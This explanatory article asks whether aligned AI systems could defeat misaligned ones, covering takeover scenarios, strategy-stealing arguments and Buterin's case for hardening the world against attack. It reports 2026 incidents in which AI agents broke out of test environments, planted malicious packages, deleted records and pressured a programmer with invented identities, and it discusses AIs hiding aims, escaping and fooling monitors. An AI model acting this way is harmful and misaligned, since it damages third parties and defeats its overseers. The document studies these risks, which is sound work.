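# Aligned and misaligned AI systems in conflict: which side would prevail

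## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the older writing in the field was about whether a single, very powerful system would do what people want. In newer work, researchers often assume that many capable AI systems exist at once, some doing what people intend and others pursuing their own aims. The question is then whether the first group could protect everyone from the second.

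A good deal of policy depends on the answer. If aligned AI can protect people from misaligned AI, governments have less need for measures that are hard to agree on, such as an international pause in AI development. If it can't, learning how to build trustworthy AI will not be enough, because someone can still build untrustworthy AI. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) reviewed the main kinds of attack and defense and were unsure which has the advantage. They concluded that humanity might face a threat to its existence even after researchers had solved the technical problem of making AI do what its owners want.

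### Terms

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and acts on its own over many steps, which is roughly how Scientific American defines it. A chatbot can suggest ideas for a holiday, while an agent can search for flights, compare prices, pay with the customer's card and put the dates in a calendar.

An AI is aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives nearly the same definition as a first approximation, but calls these people "designers/users". For example, an aligned AI travel agent that finds no flight within the budget says so. A misaligned AI pursues aims those people do not intend, openly or in secret. If training rewarded the travel agent for completed bookings, it might buy a ticket over the budget and leave the price out of its summary.

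The word "tries" matters in that definition because an aligned agent can still book the wrong date by mistake. An aligned AI may also harm people other than its owner. If it works for a thief, it helps the thief. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that some owners may want their AI to seize power, perhaps because they think it would run the world better. Anyone defending against takeover would have to deal with that AI too, even though it is aligned with its owner.

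Compute is the computing power, supplied by chips, that trains and runs AI models. A laptop uses a little to blur the background of a video call, while a large data center has enough to run many agents at once. According to Inside Privacy, more compute, better algorithms and larger datasets have driven the recent advances in AI. In a conflict, each side's compute would determine how many AIs it could run and how fast they worked.

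Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. If humans can still take back control, the AI systems have not taken over. Otto and SammyDMartin define the term similarly, saying that people can stop the AI until a takeover happens, but not afterwards. They add that good defenses can delay the point of no return or prevent it altogether.

A mixed population is a world in which capable aligned and misaligned AIs operate at the same time. A small-scale example is a hospital that buys its scheduling, billing and security agents from three vendors and does not know that the billing agent falsifies its records to score well on accuracy.

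### Why a mixture is plausible

Many companies in several countries build capable models, and each has its own data, training methods and tolerance for risk, so their models are unlikely to all behave alike. Even models from the same company differ. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recreated a hacking exercise that had gone wrong and tested several of its models in it. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training account for the improvement, though it found no single root cause for the original fault. It is also cautious about the numbers because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated.

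Testing ought to catch the bad models before release, and it often fails to. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its first search for incidents, through roughly 141,000 records, missed a break-in from January 2026 that came to light only in August. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. (Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch the behavior reliably in Anthropic's trials.)

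AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. A test that finds one agent aligned may not predict how agents behave in a group. In the experiments of *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that were aligned alone became misaligned in groups. Verma (2026) argues more generally, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do.

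None of this guarantees a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems. Developers borrow each other's methods, so a shared method could introduce the same fault into nearly every model and leave few aligned defenders. But the faults recorded so far vary a good deal from model to model, so planning for a mixed population seems reasonable.

### What it would mean to prevail

The claim that the aligned side would win could mean that no takeover happens. It could also mean, more ambitiously, that humans keep most of the influence over the future through AIs that serve them, or only that people stay alive.

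AI takeover, loss of human influence and mass death don't always occur together. Misaligned AIs could earn a large share of the economy without gaining irreversible control, so humanity would avoid takeover but still lose much of its influence. A failed attack could release a disease that kills a great many people but leaves the survivors in charge. An AI could also take over completely and let people live.

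*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines the last case carefully. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the paper assumes one that gives no weight to human interests. Humans would have little chance of protecting themselves by force, but catastrophe would not follow automatically. To find the conditions that avert it, the paper considers four scenarios, each leaving humanity in a weaker position than the one before. In the first, humans can credibly punish the superintelligence. In the second, they can't, but rival superintelligences compete for what humans produce. In the third, there are no rivals. In the fourth, the superintelligence also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

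In the middle cases, people might survive because their work is valuable to whoever rules them. This is theory, and those people would still have lost both control and influence. "Humans lose power" and "humans die" are therefore separate predictions that need separate arguments. Some apparent disagreements about who would win probably come from confusing the two. One writer may expect humans to keep most of the world's resources while another fears a single engineered plague, and both could be right.

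### Two routes to takeover

Otto and SammyDMartin describe two ways a takeover might go, and the routes ask quite different things of a defender.

In one scenario, a misaligned AI builds up power slowly after deployment. It does useful work, and businesses, and perhaps governments and armed forces, come to depend on it. It hides its aims, which it can do because nobody can yet thoroughly audit a complex model for hidden goals. It then gains control of physical resources, for example by directing the construction of automated factories. Once it is secure enough, it attacks, perhaps with tailored biological agents or large numbers of autonomous robots, and disables the human military command at the same time.

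The other route, which they call a "blitz", is an early attack by a less capable system. This AI might be superhuman at hacking or just very fast, and about as good as a person at long-term planning, but it isn't broadly superintelligent. The danger begins inside the laboratory, during development or shortly after. The AI escapes and exploits existing weaknesses through cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, sabotage of facilities such as nuclear reactors, attempts to have known pathogens made, and mass blackmail. Its immediate aim is to create enough chaos that it can survive. It would then try to consolidate its position by paying or extorting people to build robots and run errands for it.

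Otto and SammyDMartin think a misaligned AI could plausibly gamble like this. The obvious objection is that a clever AI would wait until it was sure to win, so humanity would get no early warning. But an AI that expects its developer to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, a point they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. It may also attack to get something well short of world control, or misjudge its chances.

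They acknowledge that little evidence supports either scenario. No AI has ever taken over anything on this scale, so both scenarios rest on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. The contrast is still useful because defenders face a different problem in each. During a slow build-up they have time, but it is hard to find a hidden aim in a system that everyone relies on. A blitz is openly hostile, but defenders need to have their defenses in place before it starts.

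### What AI agents have done so far

News reports in 2026 used "rogue AI" to mean several different things. Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four of them in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to someone else's computers. Breaking out means an AI getting past the barriers its developers set around it. In a full escape, an AI keeps running somewhere its developer cannot reach. In insider infiltration, an AI works against an organization from a trusted position inside it. Breaking in and breaking out have both happened. Full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near. The slow build-up depends heavily on something like infiltration, and a blitz lasting more than a few hours would probably need a full escape.

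Most of the known cases came to light between July and September 2026. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, disclosed that an agent in one of its exercises had invented human identities and used them to press a real programmer to approve malicious code (Techdirt, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, 2026). The testers had given the agent internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's September account covers four other break-ins, all during exercises in which a model had to find secret text on a fictional target's machine. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.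 Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with its similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

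People disagree about what to call this. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". An expert in Scientific American took a similar view of the OpenAI case, saying that the agent had a task and cheated. Anthropic was at first close to this position. In July it described its incidents as nearer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation.

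By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task. This is misalignment by the definition above, since nobody wanted the models to attack real companies.

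Such recklessness is very different from seeking power, though. A reckless agent does damage while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, whereas a power-seeking agent gathers money, access and compute because these help with almost any goal, and finishing one task gives it no reason to stop. Anthropic found no aims beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The distinction is not always clear. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It was gathering resources, but on a tiny scale and for a narrow purpose. The whole account calls for caution because Anthropic was assessing its own product, and an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR had yet to report. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions, so the incidents are better evidence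 of the models' dispositions than of ordinary use.

### Five positions

None of these cases involved an aligned AI and a misaligned one fighting for lasting control of anything. Views on who would win therefore rest mostly on argument, and they fall into five broad positions.

- The larger side keeps its share: if aligned AIs begin with most of the compute and other resources, they can copy whatever works for the misaligned ones and hold on to about the same fraction of influence.
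- People can harden the world against attack, making computers, infrastructure and human bodies such difficult targets that a misaligned AI gains little even if nobody finds it.
- Aligned defenders fight with a handicap, because they must obey the law and their owners and bear the "alignment tax" (the capability, time or money given up to make an AI aligned), while an attacker need do none of this.
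- Only early action works, since by the time a misaligned AI attacks it may be too late to stop it, and so someone has to prevent dangerous systems from being built or run in the first place.
- Institutions tip the balance toward the human side, because an AI that operates within the law can draw on money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities that an outlaw AI would struggle to get.

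## The argument that the larger side keeps its share

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has long argued that good AI would defeat bad AI. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the full text of a half-joking version that LeCun posted on Facebook in 2016. He wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, other people could build a specialized AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing resources the specialized AI would win, because the malevolent AI would also have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

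In 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the claim in earnest in an interview with TIME. He wanted companies to release AI openly so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always trail. "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said. If an AI behaved badly, by accident or deliberately, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies.

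LeCun's argument depends on the defender being "smarter". A defender who is well ahead will usually win, but LeCun did not explain what would happen if the two sides were equal, or if attacking were much easier than defending. When the interviewer raised the second possibility, LeCun cited a study that found little danger of current models helping people make bioweapons, and said future systems were "a different story".

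### Christiano's argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on the good AIs being smarter. It has four steps.

1. Misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%.
2. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the misaligned AI.
3. Each group gains influence as effectively as the misaligned AI does, because it can use an equivalent strategy.
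4. There are now 100 equal competitors, so each can expect 1% of the influence over the long-run future, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

Step 3 is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to do with it, as with money, land or computer chips. Humans need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips would presumably start by earning money and buying factories. Humans can do the same and use the factories to make other things.

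Copying works best when the strategy is to gather resources, since the aligned AI can do the same things and pay the money into a different account. It also works for some alliances. A misaligned AI might deal only with partners who share its aims, and humans can do the same if their aims are at least as common, so this kind of copying is open to a majority but not to a minority. Other strategies are harder to copy, such as using obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favor one set of values.

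This does not require watching the misaligned AI. In a discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai pointed out that the misaligned AI's plan might be hidden or too complicated to understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would find the plan itself, using whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used, rather than literally copy it, just as two equally good navigation apps find the same shortcut.

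Under this argument, each side's expected influence is proportional to its starting resources, so a side that starts with half can expect half the influence. The argument does not show that the aligned side will start with 99% of the resources. Rohin Shah, another researcher who replied to Christiano, found that starting point puzzling. He mostly worried about people deploying AI without solving alignment, and in that case he expected misaligned AIs to get most of the resources.

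### The origin in board games

The name comes from the mathematician John Nash's proof that the first player can always win the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells. Red tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom, Blue tries to connect the left side to the right, and a draw is impossible.

Suppose Red moves first and Blue has a strategy that always wins. Red can claim any cell, ignore it, and then play as if moving second, using Blue's strategy with the colors and directions swapped. If the strategy calls for the cell Red already owns, Red claims another at random. Red must then win. But both players cannot win, so Blue cannot have such a strategy. Since there are no draws, Red must have one.

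The proof requires that extra stones never hurt the player who owns them, a condition that *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) states explicitly. The condition holds less clearly in war, where an extra city brings its owner people and factories but is also one more place to defend.

Nash's proof also does not show which first move wins for Red. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) proves that finding such a move is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of games resembling Hex, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for problems this hard. A defender might therefore have a winning strategy but fail to find it in time. Christiano's version partly avoids this difficulty because it only requires the aligned AI to search as well as its rival.

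### Taylor's result on coalitions

Hex has two players and one winner, but Christiano needed a result about many competitors who divide something up. He took it from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a total of 1 among the players, with nobody getting less than zero. The division can also depend on facts the players don't know. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

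Let k be a whole number greater than 1. Taylor proved that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows everyone else's policies, it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k of the total, whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. For example, when k = 100, a coalition with 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the total.

We can treat everyone outside the coalition as one opposing group, which contains at most 1/k of the players. The coalition forms k − 1 teams of the same size as that group, and each team chooses its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the opponents. The k groups are then interchangeable, so each has the same expected share. Those shares can't add up to more than 1, so the opponents expect at most 1/k and the coalition gets the rest.

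Majorities that fall between these fractions do less well. Suppose five players with a dollar each choose red or blue. Those who pick the more popular color give up their dollars, and the others split that money. If two allies choose different colors, the other three do best when two of them pick one color and the third picks the other, which leaves each side with $2.50. The three are 60% of the players but have only half the money. As a reader of Taylor's post noted, even a coalition of nearly two-thirds may be unable to get more than half.

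Minorities have no useful general guarantee. Taylor described a game in which players pick a number and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. A majority can secretly choose a number at random and have all its members pick it, so outsiders have to guess. With a thousand numbers, they guess right one time in a thousand. This fails if the minority can spy on the majority, which Taylor thought was easier than the reverse. Her main result is safer in this respect, because each team only has to coordinate as well as its opponents do.

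She also saw a problem in applying the result to the real world, where the best action depends on a player's circumstances. Buying a nearby mine, for example, is a good plan only for someone who lives near one. So the majority would have to copy the opponents' general method of turning circumstances into resources, and it isn't obvious how to work out that method from the opponents' actions.

### Where copying fails

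Christiano listed eleven ways his assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, in a reply to the post, sorted most of them by cause.

The argument can fail because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Christiano considered the most important failure to be one where people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones, so that building a smarter AI is a good strategy for the AI but useless to people. Institutions that pursue simple, measurable targets might also outgrow those that serve people well, though he thought institutions were still fairly weak compared with humans. A simple ideology may be easier to spread than subtle values. AIs with simple, explicit goals might agree on a compromise and act as one large coalition while human groups are still bargaining. He thought humans had reasonable answers to this last problem, such as dividing the proceeds of joint projects or holding lotteries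 for control.

People also want things other than influence. If the misaligned AI invests all its resources in gaining future influence and humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share might be nearer 10% than 1%. Humans want to stay alive, so an enemy can threaten them with an engineered plague. They want to keep talking to each other, which exposes them to manipulation. An attacker who cannot defeat an AI that does whatever Paul wants may be able to manipulate Paul into wanting something else.

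A third cause is that the total is not fixed, as it is in Taylor's games. Somebody can threaten to destroy everything, or take risks with the whole world that a more careful rival would refuse. (The two remaining failures, changes in human values over generations and possible effects on simulated civilizations, have little to do with fighting.)

In a violent contest, the argument's failures that involve destruction probably matter most. Misaligned AIs could use a plague against humans, but humans couldn't respond the same way, because software doesn't catch diseases. Misaligned AIs are vulnerable because they need power stations, chips and cooling, but aligned AIs need these too. Threats can also be one-sided. In Christiano's example, a group with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they would be the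 main victims. He had no firm view of how serious this was but could imagine it being "a big deal".

Christiano was less worried about recklessness because he thought it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai replied that some humans do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and that they could build AIs with this goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. The break-ins by Anthropic's models are a reason to give recklessness more weight than he did in 2019.

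Negotiation may not help in the worst cases. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguished races that every side would like to stop from conflicts that one side is content to continue. Two rivals who both want to keep their resources for later can agree to build fewer weapons. But what Carlsmith called "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume as fast as possible, gain nothing from a treaty if they like building weapons. He left open whether such values were realistic.

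*The strategy-stealing assumption* concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth for people to act as if it were. In a poll of readers on that claim, 18 of the 23 who gave a probability put it below 50%, and the median was 28%. The respondents were a small, self-selected group from one online community, so the poll mainly shows that people who know the assumption well disagree about it.

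### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai worried more generally that an AI that respects its users' wishes may also act on their mistakes about how to get what they want. It would then compete badly against an AI that plans directly for its own goals, especially one that looks for human errors to exploit. Users may also never ask for a subtle strategy because they can't understand it.

Christiano replied that he had in mind a broader instruction than "start a car company", which could leave the user stuck with a bad idea. The user would say something like "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it", or ask for influence to use later. The AI would act on what the user would want after careful reflection. If the user expects a rival's resources to prove more useful, an AI that serves the user well should gather the same resources.

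Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow instructions when he argued that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the narrow methods were steps in training, and that the finished AI would know as much about useful resources as its rivals. Wei Dai also gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can tell that the opponent is taking better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to an AI that plays directly to win.

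Christiano's reply answers only the simplest form of the objection, because a sensible owner can delegate strategy without giving up the goal. But the chess example suggests that the more the aligned side has to match a superhuman opponent, the fewer of its own AI's decisions people will be able to check, and they will have to trust that it is aligned.

### One dominant AI or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is probably safer if a large number of AIs survive than if one defeats all the others and dominates the world. Suppose each new AI capable of seeking power has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI dominates, humanity has a 10% chance of a good ruler and a 90% chance of a bad one. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be humanity's allies.

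They give two reasons. Humanity might survive with only a minority of aligned AIs, as long as there are enough to form a critical mass. People could also form a coalition with unaligned AIs, as small states gain influence through alliances with larger ones. But a world of many AIs could see long and pointless wars, in which humans might die as "civilian casualties". The authors admit that if such wars were likely enough, a gamble on one AI could be the better choice.

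The chance that no AI is aligned depends on whether the AIs are independent. If each has a 90% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, there is still a 12% chance that none of 20 AIs is aligned (0.9 to the power of 20), and with 100 the chance is about 1 in 38,000. But if they would all share the same fault from training, the chance stays at 90% however many there are.

Even with independent AIs, humanity's average share of influence may be the same in both worlds. A 10% chance of having all the influence and a guaranteed 10% share both average 10%. The world with the large population of AIs is better if a tenth of the influence is enough to keep people alive. That is plausible if the misaligned AIs are rivals that want allies. It is much less plausible if any one of them can release a plague, since there would be nine potential attackers for every defender.

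### Why influence does not guarantee survival

The same difficulty arises when the aligned side is far larger. Suppose Christiano's assumption holds perfectly and humans start with 99% of the resources. Their expected share of influence is then 99%, but this is an average. They could be certain to keep 99% of the influence, or they could have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of dying out.

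Repeated attacks make it more likely that one will succeed. If aligned AIs had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt to start a catastrophic pandemic, and misaligned AIs made 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Afterwards the aligned AIs could destroy the attackers' data centers and still hold nearly all the world's chips, money and factories, but they would have failed to prevent the deaths.

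Christiano recognized that "do what this human wants" is a simple goal only while the human is there to ask. He suggested that, as an extreme precaution, AIs could put some people into storage and revive them later, though he thought this would almost certainly be unnecessary and that most people would hate it. Wei Dai noticed that he and Christiano had both used "strategy-stealing assumption" in two senses. Sometimes they meant only that humans could gain their share of influence, and sometimes that this would also lead to an acceptable outcome, including human survival.

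Christiano's best answer is that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. Humans with 99% of the resources have no use for a plague of their own, but they could guard the laboratories and shut down any AI that tried to make one. They would have to find the misaligned AI in time and agree to act against it, however, and having more resources does not ensure either.

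## The argument for hardening the world against attack

Hardening would make it less important to find every misaligned AI in time, because an attacker gains little from a virus that barely spreads or a search for software flaws that turns up nothing.

The best-known advocate of this approach is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and that people should choose them deliberately because the profit motive won't lead people to them. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he gave Switzerland as a model. Its mountains made it hard to invade, which he thinks helped it stay free, and he wants technology that does the same for everyone.

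In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to AI takeover. *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, the American company OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and a misaligned AI named Consensus-1 ends up in control. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

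Buterin objected that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, even though the story also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors. A slightly weaker AI on the human side could then be enough to defend people.

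### Multiplying protections against a plague

R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If protective measures push that average below 1, an outbreak dies out. Buterin suggests that filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, might cut it by another factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction would be 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Buterin estimates the total at "perhaps 10-20x" and thinks that would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

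The margin is thin, because estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring an R0 of 18 down to exactly 1, at which each case still causes another, and a tenfold cut would leave it at 1.8. Buterin's own estimates also vary. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagined a plague with an R0 of 18 and said that cleaner air might bring it down to "nine or even less", possibly only a twofold cut. The three measures together would then cut R0 ninefold, to 2. In the simplest epidemic model, a disease with an R0 of 2 eventually infects about 80% of people. He offers the numbers as illustrations and says that much better ones are possible, but the conclusion is sensitive to them.

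Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure removes the same fraction of whatever transmission the others leave. That would be wrong if, for example, 80 of every 100 infections happened in public buildings and 20 at home. Filters go only into public buildings, and warnings send infected people home, where they still infect their families.

| Measures | Public infections | Home infections | Total | Cut |
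|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | none |
| Filters | 5 | 20 | 25 | 4x |
| Warnings | 13.3 | 20 | 33.3 | 3x |
| Filters and warnings | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8x |
| Both, plus stronger immunity | 0.6 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 7.2x |

Each measure is as good on its own as Buterin supposes, but the total reduction is about 7-fold instead of 18-fold, because filters and warnings miss the same infections. Filters at home would help. The measures might also reinforce each other, since people in cleaner air inhale a smaller dose, which a stronger immune system may clear more easily. But an intelligent attacker would look for gaps that several defenses share, or cut the power to the filters and sensors at the same time.

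Early warning is probably a better answer to the scenario than the 18-fold cut. Consensus-1's plan depends on secrecy, and devices that sequence unfamiliar viruses from the environment could expose it even if they did little to slow the spread. Buterin acknowledged that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, but he thought neither could give an attacker a sudden, clean victory.

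### Why a partly failed attack might deter

Buterin expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. To deter an attack, though, defenses only have to make it likely that the attack would partly fail. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose if survivors find out what it did and fight back, so it may decide not to attack.

This argument fits a slow build-up of power better than a blitz by an AI that has little to lose.

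Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, partly agreed. He suspected that real events would be messier than his scenario and could imagine a long war instead of a single decisive attack. But he thought a deceptive AI would probably win that war too if it was the world's first superintelligence and both its developer and the US government trusted it. If he is right, a partial failure would do little more than delay the AI, so the risk of one is a weak deterrent.

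### Three conditions

Buterin's defenses work only under three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, including protection from germs and drones, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

He thought local control was uncertain, since governments might all depend on one contractor or might choose a mixture of local and open-source systems. Kokotajlo accepted that the three conditions would prevent a sudden total victory, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. He wrote that even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies. Finnveden, who also joined this discussion, took local control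 to be Buterin's answer, since it might prevent any single AI from commanding a whole military, even the American one. But Finnveden worried that AIs from different developers could all turn out misaligned and agree to divide the spoils.

Buterin believes that hacking will favor defenders in the long run. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug finder would do a lot of damage at first. Once everyone has such tools, he argues, developers will run them on each program before release, leaving attackers nothing to find. He expects some bugs to survive in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

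He admits that he is more optimistic about this than security experts usually are. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got from an AI research tool. This is thin support for a forecast about superintelligence. He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario suggests. This is a good criticism of the scenario, but defenders benefit only if some of those copies work for them.

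Even perfect code fails if someone breaks the cryptography it relies on. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reported that Buterin himself sees this danger. In December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*. Much of the world uses the same few cryptographic methods, so an AI that broke one of them could get through many defenses at once.

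### Advisers against persuasion

The interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out to Buterin that people are harder to patch than software. Buterin suggested putting a machine between the person and the attacker. Some cryptocurrency wallets already do this in a small way by simulating a payment and showing the user the result before any money moves.

By 2025 he wanted everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person aided by a "slightly less" superintelligent analyzer. He recognized that reaching everyone quickly would be hard, and thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

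Kokotajlo replied that in his darker ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain's only close competitor is DeepCent, whose AI is also misaligned, and American leaders would be right not to trust an adviser built in China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. His example is evidence that people build defenses late, but it doesn't show that the defenses would fail.

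### Three months or six

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan, such as a plague, and that an aligned superintelligence working with a technology company could prepare quickly enough. But he doubted that an aligned system would be close enough behind the leader. He thought a defender six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the defender had missed, or undermine its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the alignment tax alone to exceed three months.

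The researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month delay "seems fine". He expected both a takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure to take years. An AI with a better design for a drone factory still has to build the factory, which gives a defender time to respond.

A six-month lead matters more the faster AI is improving. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs speed up research on algorithms tenfold by June 2027 and about fiftyfold by September, when the company makes a year's worth of progress every week. If that pace lasted, a six-month lead would equal about 26 years of research without the speed-up, and a three-month lead about 13. That pace probably wouldn't last, since OpenBrain is about to reach the limits of its current methods.

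Buterin had already conceded part of this to 80,000 Hours. He said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if capability doubles every three months, an AI that is six months behind is a quarter as capable as the leader. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same delay leaves it 1/64 as capable.

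Slow construction doesn't always help the defender either. An AI that plans to conquer the world with robots needs a lot of factories, so Davidson's argument is strong there. Releasing a virus takes far less construction than defending against one, which requires filters and sensors in millions of homes and offices. Against a plague, a defender six months behind may be too late unless people installed the protection beforehand.

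In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo was clearer about how long alignment would take, saying that it would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. In a race at full speed, a company that stopped to align its AI would therefore fall more than Davidson's six months behind. Kokotajlo wants everyone to slow down, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by his team, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

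### Armoring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting every possible attacker would require a dominant power to watch everyone, and a powerful AI could subvert that surveillance system and use it to attack. Defenses such as air filters would be of little use to an attacker.

Kokotajlo also prefers hardening where it is practical. But he noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor, and he thinks superintelligence is a similar case. In his view, the world might tolerate some weaker misaligned AIs, but the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned. By 2026 he was recommending both hardening, mainly against terrorists who use AI, and models that refuse dangerous requests.

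Buterin also supports alignment research and a slowdown, so he and Kokotajlo mostly disagree about what to do if the leading AI turns out misaligned anyway. Kokotajlo thinks people would then be close to defeat. Buterin thinks they should prepare for that case, and that building one dominant AI would take away their means of resisting it. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he made a similar argument against "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would seek a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. Kokotajlo doesn't want a single dominant AI either, and favors international control of AI development with several companies near the frontier.

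### Who builds the defenses

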